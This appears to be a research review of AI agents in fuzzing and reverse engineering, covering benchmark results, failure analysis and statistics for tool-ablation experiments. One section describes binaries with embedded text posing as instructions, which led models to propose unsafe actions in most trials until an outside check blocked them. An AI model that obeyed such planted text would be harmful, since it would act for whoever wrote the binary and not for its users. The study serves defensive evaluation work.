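The test favored the fuzzer, which didn't have to search harnesses that led to no bugs or handle a whole contest at once. Some finalists missed bugs that fuzzing could find because of practical problems. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably caused two systems to fail. Another had a bug that crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded the input that triggered it. However, a longer test or a different fuzzer might have found more than 34.

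Of the 22 bugs that only the finalists found, 15 were in tasks where teams were given a recent code change and had to find what it had broken. A model can read the change and write an input to test it. Directed fuzzers are designed for such tasks, but the two teams that used them found no bugs there that all the other teams had missed. Reaching other bugs required valid compressed data, URL encoding or text patterns, which random changes rarely produce.

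Both of the C bugs that no model found required several steps of encryption or bit manipulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that build up as a model works through the steps, and suggest checking its work with tools. An agent that can run scripts can use one to do the encryption.

Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the finalists' advantage over fuzzing, because few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzers. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it by removing the models.

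### Counts of who found what

Two teams published counts of what each part of their own system found. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their model-based strategies found nearly all the bugs in three practice rounds, while libFuzzer found only one or two. Most of the crashing inputs came within the first 30 minutes.

The count credits whichever part found a bug, so it doesn't mean the fuzzer was hardly worth running. If a model finds a bug in 20 minutes, the count can't show whether libFuzzer would have found it after two hours. The team also ran only one fuzzer, with no special settings. Sheng and colleagues think they probably missed bugs by not adding others.

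Kim and colleagues give a breakdown for the winning system. Its bug-finding modules produced 118 crashing inputs that passed the organisers' automatic check, though many of them triggered the same bugs:

| Module | Crashing inputs in C projects | Crashing inputs in Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-language module | 76 | 8 |
| C module | 18 | not used |
| Java module | not used | 15 |

The logs don't show which module produced the remaining input. All three modules combine fuzzers with models, so this breakdown doesn't separate the effects of fuzzers from those of models either. The multi-language module alone included concolic execution, model-written dictionaries, descriptions of input formats and an agent that wrote inputs directly.

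Zhang and colleagues list the lack of an ablation as a limitation of their study. They say the most accurate method would be to move every team's techniques onto one platform and measure each with the same resources, but they judged this too expensive because the systems are large and use models heavily. OSS-CRS, an open-source project that grew out of the contest, is working towards such a platform.

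## What stops an agent that already has all the tools?

An agent with a full set of tools usually fails because it hasn't understood the program or because it holds on to a wrong idea for too long. On SRE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, eight models had the same disassembler, decompiler and debugger, and their average scores ranged from 0.21 to 5.55 out of 6. The weakest models lost most of their points to missing symbols and protection against analysis, while the strongest model lost almost none. Results like these don't directly measure how much models would gain from better tools.

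### Where runs stall

A solve rate doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped one step before the flag from one that never opened the file, so Benkraouda and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. Their method, Reveree, splits reverse engineering into eight stages, illustrated here with the toy password checker. The last two columns show the share of runs that reached each stage on the harder of their two task sets, 61 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. A run can skip stages, so the shares don't fall steadily.

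| Stage | With the toy checker | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the file | A Linux program for an ordinary PC processor | 100% | 99% |
| Map the surface | Disassemble or decompile the program | 64% | 82% |
| Follow the control flow | See which branch leads to "return 1" | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the algorithm | Notice that the loop flips one bit of each letter | 76% | 46% |
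| Name the algorithm | Call it an XOR cipher | 44% | 21% |
| Extract the conditions | State what each of the five letters must equal | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | Write a script that flips the bits back | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the flag | Submit "maple" | 100% | 0% |

The first two and last two stages leave traces in the log, which Reveree detects with fixed rules. For example, a run that never called a disassembler or decompiler can't have reached the second stage. The four middle stages happen in the model's reasoning, so a separate language model judges them. This judge isn't shown the flag or whether the run succeeded, and it must quote a specific step for every stage it credits. To check the method, one of the researchers labelled 15 runs by hand. The labels agreed with Reveree in all 60 decisions about the first two and last two stages, and in 53 of the 60 about the middle four. In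 six of the seven disagreements, the judge was too strict.

Solved and failed runs look similar until the agent has to recognise what the code computes. Most agents that failed had looked at the code, but few had stated the conditions a correct input must meet. In at least 35% of failed runs, the agent wrote a solver without first stating those conditions. Many of these agents probably didn't fully understand the problem.

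Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that understanding is the bottleneck on hard tasks. That is plausible, but some of the gap between failed and solved runs exists because failed runs come disproportionately from harder tasks. About half of the solved runs also never stated the conditions. On the easier picoCTF tasks, failed runs reached more of the analysis stages than solved ones, apparently because many successful agents found a shortcut to the flag.

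Agents can also stall later in a task. On the encryption tasks by Chen and colleagues, even weaker models earned some points for naming the encryption method and finding the key, but scores fell sharply for rewriting the encryption and finding the accepted input. The human experts found the keys easily and had more trouble naming the method.

### More money and more effort

Half of Reveree's 852 failed runs ended because the agent ran out of budget. The agent gave up in another 25% and reached the limit on planning rounds in 19%. Only 4% ended with a tool error.

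The researchers then relaxed the limits to see whether the agents could solve the tasks they had failed. When the budget rose from $3 to $5 per task, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of its failed tasks and GPT-5 solved 10%. GPT-5.3 Codex had given up in 98% of its failures, and it solved 15% of them when a prompt told it to persist. Benkraouda and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. Even these small gains may overstate the effect of the changes, because the agents would probably have solved some of the tasks on an identical second attempt, and the researchers didn't measure how many.

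Higher reasoning effort had mixed effects. Opus 4.7's solve rate fell from 52% at low effort to 45% at the highest setting, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex did best at their highest settings. The models had one attempt per task on at most 61 tasks, so these differences amount to six tasks or fewer.

### From reading code to building a solver

On the harder tasks, successful agents moved from reading the code to writing a script, while failing agents kept rereading. Reveree measures this as

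$$\text{pivot} = \frac{\text{reading steps followed directly by a scripting step}}{\text{reading steps followed by any step}}$$

An agent that decompiles `main`, decompiles `check_password` and then writes a script has a pivot of 1/2. To compare solved and failed runs, the researchers used Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{solved run has the higher value}) - P(\text{failed run has the higher value})$$

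A delta of 0 means no difference, and a delta of 1 means every solved run had a higher value than every failed one. Delta was between 0.22 and 0.38 for the pivot and between −0.36 and −0.48 for the share of repeated commands, so repetition was the stronger sign of failure. Failed runs also spent more of their time executing the program, like the heavy gdb users in the encryption tasks.

An agent can write a correct solver only once it understands the code, so the pivot may result from understanding rather than cause success. The prompting experiments give some evidence that habits matter. ReAct prompting makes the agent write out its reasoning before each action, and Reflexion makes it review its failed attempts. With either, agents reanalysed the whole program about once per run instead of three times. GPT-5.4 solved 34% of the harder tasks with the standard prompt, 46% with ReAct and 37%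 with Reflexion. But Opus 4.7 did just as well with a running list of facts and hypotheses as with Reflexion, and across models that list barely reduced how often agents reanalysed the program.

### Solved or remembered?

An agent that has memorised a published solution can solve the task without tools or understanding. To test for this, Benkraouda and colleagues gave three models only each task's description, without the binary, and asked for the flag. Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). It matched at least four consecutive characters for 25.9% of the flags, but matches that short are easy to guess because flags often contain words that fit the task's theme. On NYU CTF Bench, no model produced a complete flag or partially matched more than 3.3% of the flags.

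The researchers also renamed tasks or paraphrased their descriptions, then reran the ones that each model had solved. On picoCTF, the solve rate fell by at most 5 points. On NYU CTF Bench, it fell by 8 points for Opus 4.7, by 13 to 19 for GPT-5.3 Codex and by 25 to 30 for GPT-5. The researchers attribute the drops to the models' reliance on surface cues. But each model had attempted each task only once, so it would have failed some of the tasks it had solved even if they were rerun unchanged. The drop was larger on NYU CTF Bench, which had almost no sign of memorised flags, and this suggests that chance played a considerable part.

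Spence and colleagues avoided the problem by writing SRE-Bench from scratch. It contains the 19 private programs from DAPLab's test of five models, and took experts more than 5,000 hours to build. A test with file compressors shows why they used private code. They changed about 200 lines of gzip, a well-known compressor with public source code, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 worked out the altered format in all eight builds, for $2 to $3 each. With the private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven builds at $31 each, and GPT-5.5 in three at $24 each. The private format is also more elaborate than gzip's, so familiarity with gzip explains only some of the gap.

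### The same tools for every model

SRE-Bench's programs are network services, text-based games, file compressors, harmless imitations of malware, and firmware for an invented chip. The researchers compiled them in different ways to get 262 binaries, each with six automatically graded tasks. These tasks include writing the missing decompressor for a file compressor and triggering hidden behaviours in a game that never occur in normal play. Every agent had Ghidra, radare2, gdb, angr and several other tools.

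In the public setting, the models ran with their usual safeguards against misuse, in one simple scaffold, for up to 500 steps and six hours:

| Model | Graded runs, of 262 | Average score, of 6 | Fully solved, of graded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% |
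| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% |

A run had no grade if the model refused the task or ran out of context. GPT-6 Astra refused often, and none of its runs on games or firmware received a grade. Games later turned out to be its weakest category, so the 5.55 somewhat overstates its performance. On DAPLab's results page, which counts missing results as zero, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 57% of the binaries.

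The unrestricted setting removed the safeguards and the budget limits. The models ran in their makers' own agents, Codex and Claude Code, and the main results come from four attempts per binary at the highest effort:

| Model | Fully solved in one attempt | Fully solved within four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

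GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in this setting than in the public one, though it had the same kinds of analysis tools in both. It averaged only 196 steps in the public setting, so the 500-step limit probably wasn't the main obstacle there. The scaffold may have been, but it was one of several things that changed between the settings.

Scores from the two settings therefore aren't comparable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 88.0% for its model in the same row as 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score matches the public setting, in which Opus 5 had safeguards and a simpler scaffold. The released version of GPT-6 Astra also refuses more advanced security tasks, so most customers can't get the performance behind the 88.0% score.

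Extra reasoning effort helped much more here, with newer models and larger programs, than in Reveree, where it turned few failures into successes. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 5.8% of the binaries per attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at the highest, where it wrote about eight times as much. GPT-6 Astra rose from 52.3% at low effort to 88.0% with more effort.

GPT-6 Astra still failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts at the highest effort. It failed all four attempts on only two binaries, and both succeeded and failed on 69. It can usually produce a right answer within four attempts, but nobody has tested whether it can tell which of the four is right. It solved the compressor tasks in nearly every attempt and the games in 68%. Part of the difference may come from how easily an agent can check its work. It can test a decompressor by compressing a file of its own and restoring it, but the hidden behaviours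 in the games give no sign that they have occurred.

### What missing symbols and protection cost

Companies and malware authors often protect a binary against analysis. They may keep the code encrypted until it runs, hide readable text, interfere with debuggers, or translate part of the program into an invented instruction set that no decompiler supports. The program behaves the same, but the tools return much less information.

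SRE-Bench has builds with and without symbols, and with and without protection. The symbol column below gives the range for each group of models on unprotected binaries. The last column compares the cost per point on protected and unprotected binaries.

| Model | Score lost without symbols | Average score with protection | Cost per point with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | almost none | 5.73 | 1.5 times |
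| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10–15% | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10–15% | 0.32 | 15 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10–15% | 0.33 | 9 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 50–71% | 0.11 | 13 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50–71% | 0.08 | 20 times |
| Grok 4.5 | 50–71% | 0.02 | 35 times |
| GLM 5.2 | 50–71% | 0.00 | no points |

Spence and colleagues suspect that weaker models rely mainly on names to work out what a program does. Compiler optimisation, which people have long found difficult, hardly affected the four strongest models but lowered the others' scores by 17% to 41%.

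Protection also separated the stronger models. On otherwise identical builds, adding protection cut Claude Fable 5.1's score from 5.33 points to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10. GPT-6 Astra consistently got through the protection first, which took some extra work, and then had an ordinary program to study. Radey and colleagues had expected agents to fail on protected binaries because agents rely on code patterns from their training. Their prediction held for most of these models but not for the strongest.

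The effect of protection also depended on the setting. In the unrestricted tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 64% of the unprotected binaries and about 47% of the protected ones. Claude Mythos 5.1's rate fell from 54% to about 52%.

### Wrong ideas that persist

Logs can reveal what an agent was doing when it failed. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (2026), gave 24 reverse-engineering tasks from 2025 contests to three agents: Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per task, and at least one agent solved 21 of the tasks. The researchers found four recurring weaknesses. Their results table has 41 entries in which an agent failed a task, with two sets of tools for the first two agents, and many entries list more than one weakness:

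| Weakness | What the agent does | Entries, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan persistence | Continues with an approach that keeps failing | 26 |
| Context limitation | Loses track of earlier evidence in a long run | 16 |
| Over-trust in observations | Treats a tool's output or its own guess as fact | 13 |
| Training bias | Expects familiar code and reaches for familiar methods | 7 |

In one task, the decompiled code appeared to check the password with a decoy function that the program never runs. Several agents analysed that function and submitted a wrong answer. In another, heavily rearranged code led agents to try symbolic execution with angr, and some continued after the number of paths had become unmanageable.

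A third task used a public program that runs WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, but modified it to swap the meanings of the instructions. Human contestants could compare the modified program with the public source code. The agents had network access and could have looked up the source too, but they worked only from the binary, assumed the standard meanings, and all failed.

When the researchers repeated the tasks without a decompiler, Claude Code solved 17 instead of 15, and Codex solved 14 both times. The agents mostly worked from the disassembly anyway, and in one task the decompiled code hid details that Claude Code needed. Eight tasks used an invented instruction set that no decompiler supports, and agents solved six of them by writing their own emulator or disassembler. These were small programs, unlike DeepBinary's Windows components, where losing the whole disassembler server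 was a serious handicap.

The tools did seem inadequate for one task. Its program was hard to debug in the usual way, no agent found an alternative, and no human team solved the task during the contest.

### Binaries built to mislead an agent

A tool that works correctly can still give an agent false information, because whoever writes a binary decides what text it contains. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested two ways such text misleads language models.

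Text inside a program can resemble an instruction to the analyst. Two models analyzed 20 such programs, and in 35 of 40 cases they proposed the unsafe action that the text suggested. They never proposed it for clean versions of the same programs. When the prompt clearly marked the text as data, they still proposed it 15 times. A check outside the model then blocked all 15 proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests.

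Not every planted message stops an agent. SRE-Bench tested notices that politely asked agents not to analyse the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single reasoning step, and in one configuration the notice helped the agents find the protected code.

Second, an agent can mistake repeated evidence for confirmation. Suppose the toy checker contained the unused text "sends passwords to a server". A text search would find the phrase, the disassembler would show its address, and the decompiler would print it as a constant. An agent might count these as three pieces of evidence, although all three come from the same place in the file and none shows the program sending anything.

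Santos-Grueiro tested this with Ghidra, radare2 and angr on 16 programs. A rule that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 reports that combined the tools. In the eight programs also tested with one tool at a time, no single-tool report passed. When the rule grouped records by origin, it rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The extra tools made the false claim look better supported, but these were artificial programs in a fixed workflow, so the rates may not apply to an agent that can investigate further.

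### Would better tools help?

DAPLab argues that access to tools doesn't separate good models from bad ones, because nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, whatever its score. Other evidence supports this, since agents in DeepBinary read faulty functions without noticing the fault, and K-Repro performed as well without gdb as with it. But the shared tools could still be limiting every model's performance.

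SRE-Bench's paired builds give a rough idea of how much two better tools could help. A build with symbols resembles the output of a tool that restores every name, and an unprotected build resembles the output of one that removes all protection. By this measure, restoring every name would at least double the scores of the four weakest models on stripped, unprotected binaries. Removing protection would add about five points out of six to Claude Fable 5.1's score and two to GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra's score would barely change with either tool, though its runs on protected binaries would cost less.

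The claim that tools no longer limit an agent fits GPT-6 Astra fairly well on these programs but fits most of the other models badly. Even GPT-6 Astra's scores leave little room for a tool to improve them. Large commercial software can have millions of lines of code, and a handicap that makes no difference in these much smaller programs might matter there.

Better decompilers might also help with particular languages. Most models scored higher on programs written in C than on those in Rust or Go, and Spence and colleagues attribute this partly to decompilers, which produce C-like code whatever the original language. GPT-6 Astra was again an exception, with its best score on Go. It might be helped by a tool that tests an answer before the agent submits it, because on 69 binaries it produced both right and wrong answers, and a reliable check could have told them apart.

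## How should a test that removes a tool be run and read?

If an agent's score doesn't change when it loses a tool, the tool may have been useless, the agent may have found a replacement, or the test may have been too small to detect a drop. The K-Repro agent triggered 56 of 100 kernel flaws with gdb and 55 without it, but a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

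### Setting up the comparison

A team that wants to know whether a debugger helps its agent could proceed like this:

1. Write down which function of the tool is in question. gdb can disassemble code, pause a program and print its memory, and the agent may need only one of these.
2. Decide whether to remove the tool, hide it or forbid it.
3. Delete all advice about the tool from the prompt. Otherwise the agent may waste turns looking for it.
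4. Give both versions of the agent the same budget, preferably in tokens, and the same number of attempts.
5. Run both versions on the same tasks, several times each, from the same starting state. Alternate between them, because the company that hosts the model may change it during the experiment.
6. Search the logs for forbidden commands and for anything the agent used instead.

A tester can remove a tool by deleting it from the machine, hide it by leaving it off the agent's list of tools, or forbid it by telling the agent not to use it. None of these is enough on its own if the agent has a shell. The agent can reinstall a deleted program if it has internet access, find a hidden one by typing `which gdb`, or disobey the instruction.

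Pu and colleagues therefore combined methods in their K-Repro tests. To take away the utilities that configure parts of the kernel, they deleted them from the virtual machine, told the agent not to use them, and blocked any attempt to run them. They couldn't fully block access to the commit messages, so they left the messages out of the input and told the agent not to look them up with `git log`. According to the logs, the agents obeyed.

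How strictly to block a tool depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether to buy IDA Pro licences should let the agent use any other tools it finds, because the company's agents will do the same at work. An evaluator who wants to know whether inspecting a running program makes a model more dangerous has to block the other ways of inspecting it too.

### When the agent finds a substitute

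Suppose the team removes gdb from an agent that has been using it to read the toy checker's password. The agent can instead use Python to copy the five scrambled letters out of the file and flip a bit in each. It still solves the task every time, which shows that gdb is replaceable here, but not that reading the letters was useless, because the agent still needed them.

The kernel utilities are a real example. These are counts from the successful crash programs that GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote:

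| The crash program | With utilities available | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command-line utility | 31 of 56 | 2 of 46 |
| Uses netlink, a channel for configuring the kernel, from C | 21 of 56 | 34 of 46 |

In one case, the agent had written a C program that sent the kernel a faulty netlink message. When it had the firewall utility `nft`, it avoided the problem by using `nft` to write the message. Without `nft`, it read the kernel function that receives such messages, corrected its mistake and triggered the flaw from C. Both versions configured the firewall, so the test measured the extra work an agent must do to configure it without `nft`.

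Substitution is a less likely explanation for the gdb result, because Pu and colleagues found no sign that the agents had any comparable way to inspect the kernel. DeepBinary's agent did have a partial substitute for its disassembler server, WinDbg, but still found far fewer bugs without the server.

An experimenter can look for other tools that do the same job as the one removed. For a debugger such as gdb, these include `strace` (which lists a program's requests to the operating system), print statements added to the code, and scripts that read another program's memory. If the agent without gdb used one of these in half the tasks, the experimenter should report that fraction next to the score.

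### How much of a difference is noise?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for comparing two language models, and they work equally well for two versions of an agent. If each version had attempted its own set of 100 cases, the standard error of the difference in the gdb test would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

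A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, in each direction, so the true effect of removing gdb could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 13.

The same reasoning gives the number of cases needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 if the experimenter accepts a false alarm in 5% of tests where the tool does nothing. $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, each version needs

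$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560 \text{ cases}$$

At K-Repro's average of $4 per case, the two versions together would cost about $12,500. There also aren't enough cases, since KernelCTF had published only 116 when the researchers built their set.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that small tests also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 100 cases per version, a difference must be at least about 14 points to count as significant. If a tool's true effect is 5 points, a test of this size either misses it or reports it as almost three times its true size.

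Much of the noise comes from the agent. The two identical K-Repro runs had different outcomes on 18 of the 100 cases, with 11 succeeding only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token, but setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs identical. *Humans vs. Machines* also used a temperature of zero, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's five scores on one program had a standard deviation of 2.2 points out of 7.

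### Pairing and repeating

The calculation above treats the two versions as if they had attempted different cases. K-Repro's versions attempted the same 100, so it is possible to compare them case by case. Let $b$ be the number of cases that only the full version solved, and $c$ the number that only the reduced version solved. The other cases don't affect the difference, and the standard error becomes

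$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Pu and colleagues published $b$ and $c$ for the removal of commit messages. For GPT-5.1 Codex, $b$ was 18 and $c$ was 7, a drop of 11 points. The unpaired interval for this drop, −3 to 25 points, includes zero, but the paired interval, 1 to 21 points, does not. The drop is also significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for paired results, because $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 121/25 = 4.84$ is above the threshold of 3.84.

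Pairing could also change the conclusion about the kernel utilities. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max's ten-point drop without them, the paper gives a p-value of 0.20, meaning a 20% chance of a gap at least that large if the utilities made no difference. This matches the result of a test that ignores the pairing. An exact paired test would give 0.03 if the two versions disagreed on only 18 cases, as the identical runs did, and 0.10 if they disagreed on 30. Without $b$ and $c$, a reader can't tell whether the drop was significant.

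If removing gdb also led to about 18 disagreements, the interval for that test would shrink from 14 points either way to about 8. At this rate of disagreement, a paired test needs about 560 cases to detect a five-point effect, while an unpaired test needs 1,560 per version.

Repeated runs reduce the number further. Miller's formula for paired tests with $K$ runs per case and version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, (\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

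The two $\sigma^2$ terms are the run-to-run noise of each version, and $\omega^2$ is how much the tool's true effect varies from case to case. Estimated from the identical K-Repro runs, the two noise terms add up to about 0.18. If the tool helped equally on every case, $\omega^2$ would be zero, and six runs per version would reduce $n$ to 94. K-Repro's 100 cases would then be enough, and the 1,200 runs would cost about $4,800.

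A tool helps on some cases and not on others, and repeating runs doesn't reduce that variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this variation matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the cases tested. Wang also found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the variation between cases in paired comparisons, so repeating runs is usually worthwhile.

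All of these intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and recommends other methods for small tests.

### Limits, clusters and bundles

A tool can hardly improve a score that is already near the maximum, such as GPT-5.5 Pro's 6.8 out of 7 in *Humans vs. Machines*. At the other extreme, six of DeepBinary's 12 campaigns without the disassembler server found no bugs, so removing another tool couldn't have lowered their counts.

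Tasks that the agent solves about half the time leave room for the solve rate to rise or fall when the tool is removed. The experimenter should choose these tasks using runs separate from the baseline run, because chance affects which tasks the agent solves in the baseline.

A large number of bugs can also come from only a few independent targets. DeepBinary's agent found 256 bugs in three runs with IDA Pro and 209 with Ghidra, all in the same 12 binaries. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* resamples the binaries and reports an interval of 0.97 to 1.93 for the ratio of the two counts, which includes 1, or no difference. Treating every bug as an independent event would give a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.47 and make IDA Pro look clearly better.

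Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a formula for this problem. If $n$ tasks come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the tasks carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. SRE-Bench has 262 binaries built from 19 programs, about 14 per program. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they would be worth about 35 independent binaries.

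Resampling whole groups helps, but the intervals can still be too narrow when there are few groups. In one of Qiu's tests, with ten groups of maths problems, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. DeepBinary's intervals may therefore also be somewhat too narrow.

If an experimenter makes many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *Humans vs. Machines* made 90 comparisons of single models with and without the tool server, and four or five would have passed a 5% test even if the server had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, 15 were still significant.

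The correction was hard to pass with so few runs. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/252, or 0.008. All 15 results had that value, and if only 14 had, none would have passed. A model without a significant result in that study may still have changed. Six runs per version would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to 0.002.

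A test can also remove several things at once, as when the CTFAgent ablation removed both the interactive environment and the extra tools. Restoring one at a time would separate their effects.

### Why one model's result may not apply to another

A tool's effect can depend on the rest of the setup, which statisticians call an interaction. It can depend on the model, as when Gemma 4 gained far more than GPT-5.5 Pro from seeing a whole program at once. It can also depend on the token budget, since IDA Pro's advantage in DeepBinary appeared only after the first million tokens. A debugger might also help more when the agent has no source code.

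Coding agents show similar effects. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the agents' ranking reversed when the model changed, and upgrading it helped one agent more than twice as much as the others.

A factorial design measures interactions by testing every combination of conditions. For the debugger, a small one could combine three choices: with or without gdb, with source code or only a stripped binary, and a weaker or a stronger model. That makes eight versions. The budget needs no extra runs if the experimenter records the score at several points in each run, as DeepBinary did. For one of the models, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

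| The agent has | Without gdb | With gdb | Effect of gdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 55% | 56% | +1 |
| Stripped binary only | 20% | 32% | +12 |

The interaction is 12 − 1 = 11 points. A team that tested only with source code would conclude that gdb is nearly useless. The average effect of 6.5 points is far from the effect in either situation.

With 100 cases and three runs of each version, the whole design takes 2,400 runs and costs about $9,600 at K-Repro's prices. If the runs are as noisy as K-Repro's, the design could detect an average gdb effect of about 3.4 points on those cases, but an interaction would have to be about 7 points to be detected. Detecting an interaction of about 3.4 points would take four times as many runs.

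*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to analyse data like these, using statistical models to estimate how difficult each task is and how much of the variation comes from each source. Even with this method, two AI models are too few to predict how gdb would affect a third.

### The main ablations side by side

In the table below, a negative effect means the agent did worse after the change. The intervals for DeepBinary come from resampling its binaries. Those for success rates come from the formulas above and are unpaired unless marked. The *debug-gym* interval ignores the averaging over three runs, so it is probably too wide. The table includes commit messages, although they aren't a tool, to show how large an effect K-Repro's 100 cases could detect.

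| Experiment | Change | Still available | Cases and runs | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | gdb removed | Source code, memory checker, shell | 100 cases, 1 run per version | −1 point | −15 to +13 |
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex | gdb removed | The same | The same | 0 points | −14 to +14 |
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Kernel utilities removed | The same interfaces through C | The same | −10 points | −24 to +4 |
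| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex | Kernel utilities removed | The same interfaces through C | The same | +3 points | −11 to +17 |
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Commit messages removed | The code of the fix | The same | −17 points | −27 to −7 (paired) |
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex | Commit messages removed | The code of the fix | The same | −11 points | −21 to −1 (paired) |
| DeepBinary, GPT-6 Sol | Disassembler server removed | WinDbg, shell | 12 binaries, 3 runs with and 1 without | −67% bugs | −83% to −57% |
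| DeepBinary, GPT-6 Sol | Symbols removed | Ghidra, WinDbg, shell | 12 binaries, 3 runs with and 1 without | −37% bugs | −54% to −4% |
| DeepBinary, GPT-6 Sol | Ghidra replaced by IDA Pro | WinDbg, shell | 12 binaries, 3 runs each | +22% bugs | −3% to +93% |
| *Humans vs. Machines*, nine models | Tool server replaced by the whole program in the prompt | IDA Pro's decompiled code | 2 programs, 5 runs per model and version | +2.1 and +0.8 points of 7 | Corrected p-values instead: below 0.001 and 0.004 |
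| *debug-gym*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Python debugger added | Files and tests, no shell | 300 tasks, 3 runs per version | +11 points | +3 to +19 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o with o1-preview | Added packages removed | Shell, Python | 85 tasks, 5 attempts per version | −4 points | −11 to +4 |
| Nishizaka and colleagues, Claude Code | Decompiler removed | Disassembly | 24 tasks, up to 3 attempts per version | +8 points | −18 to +35 |
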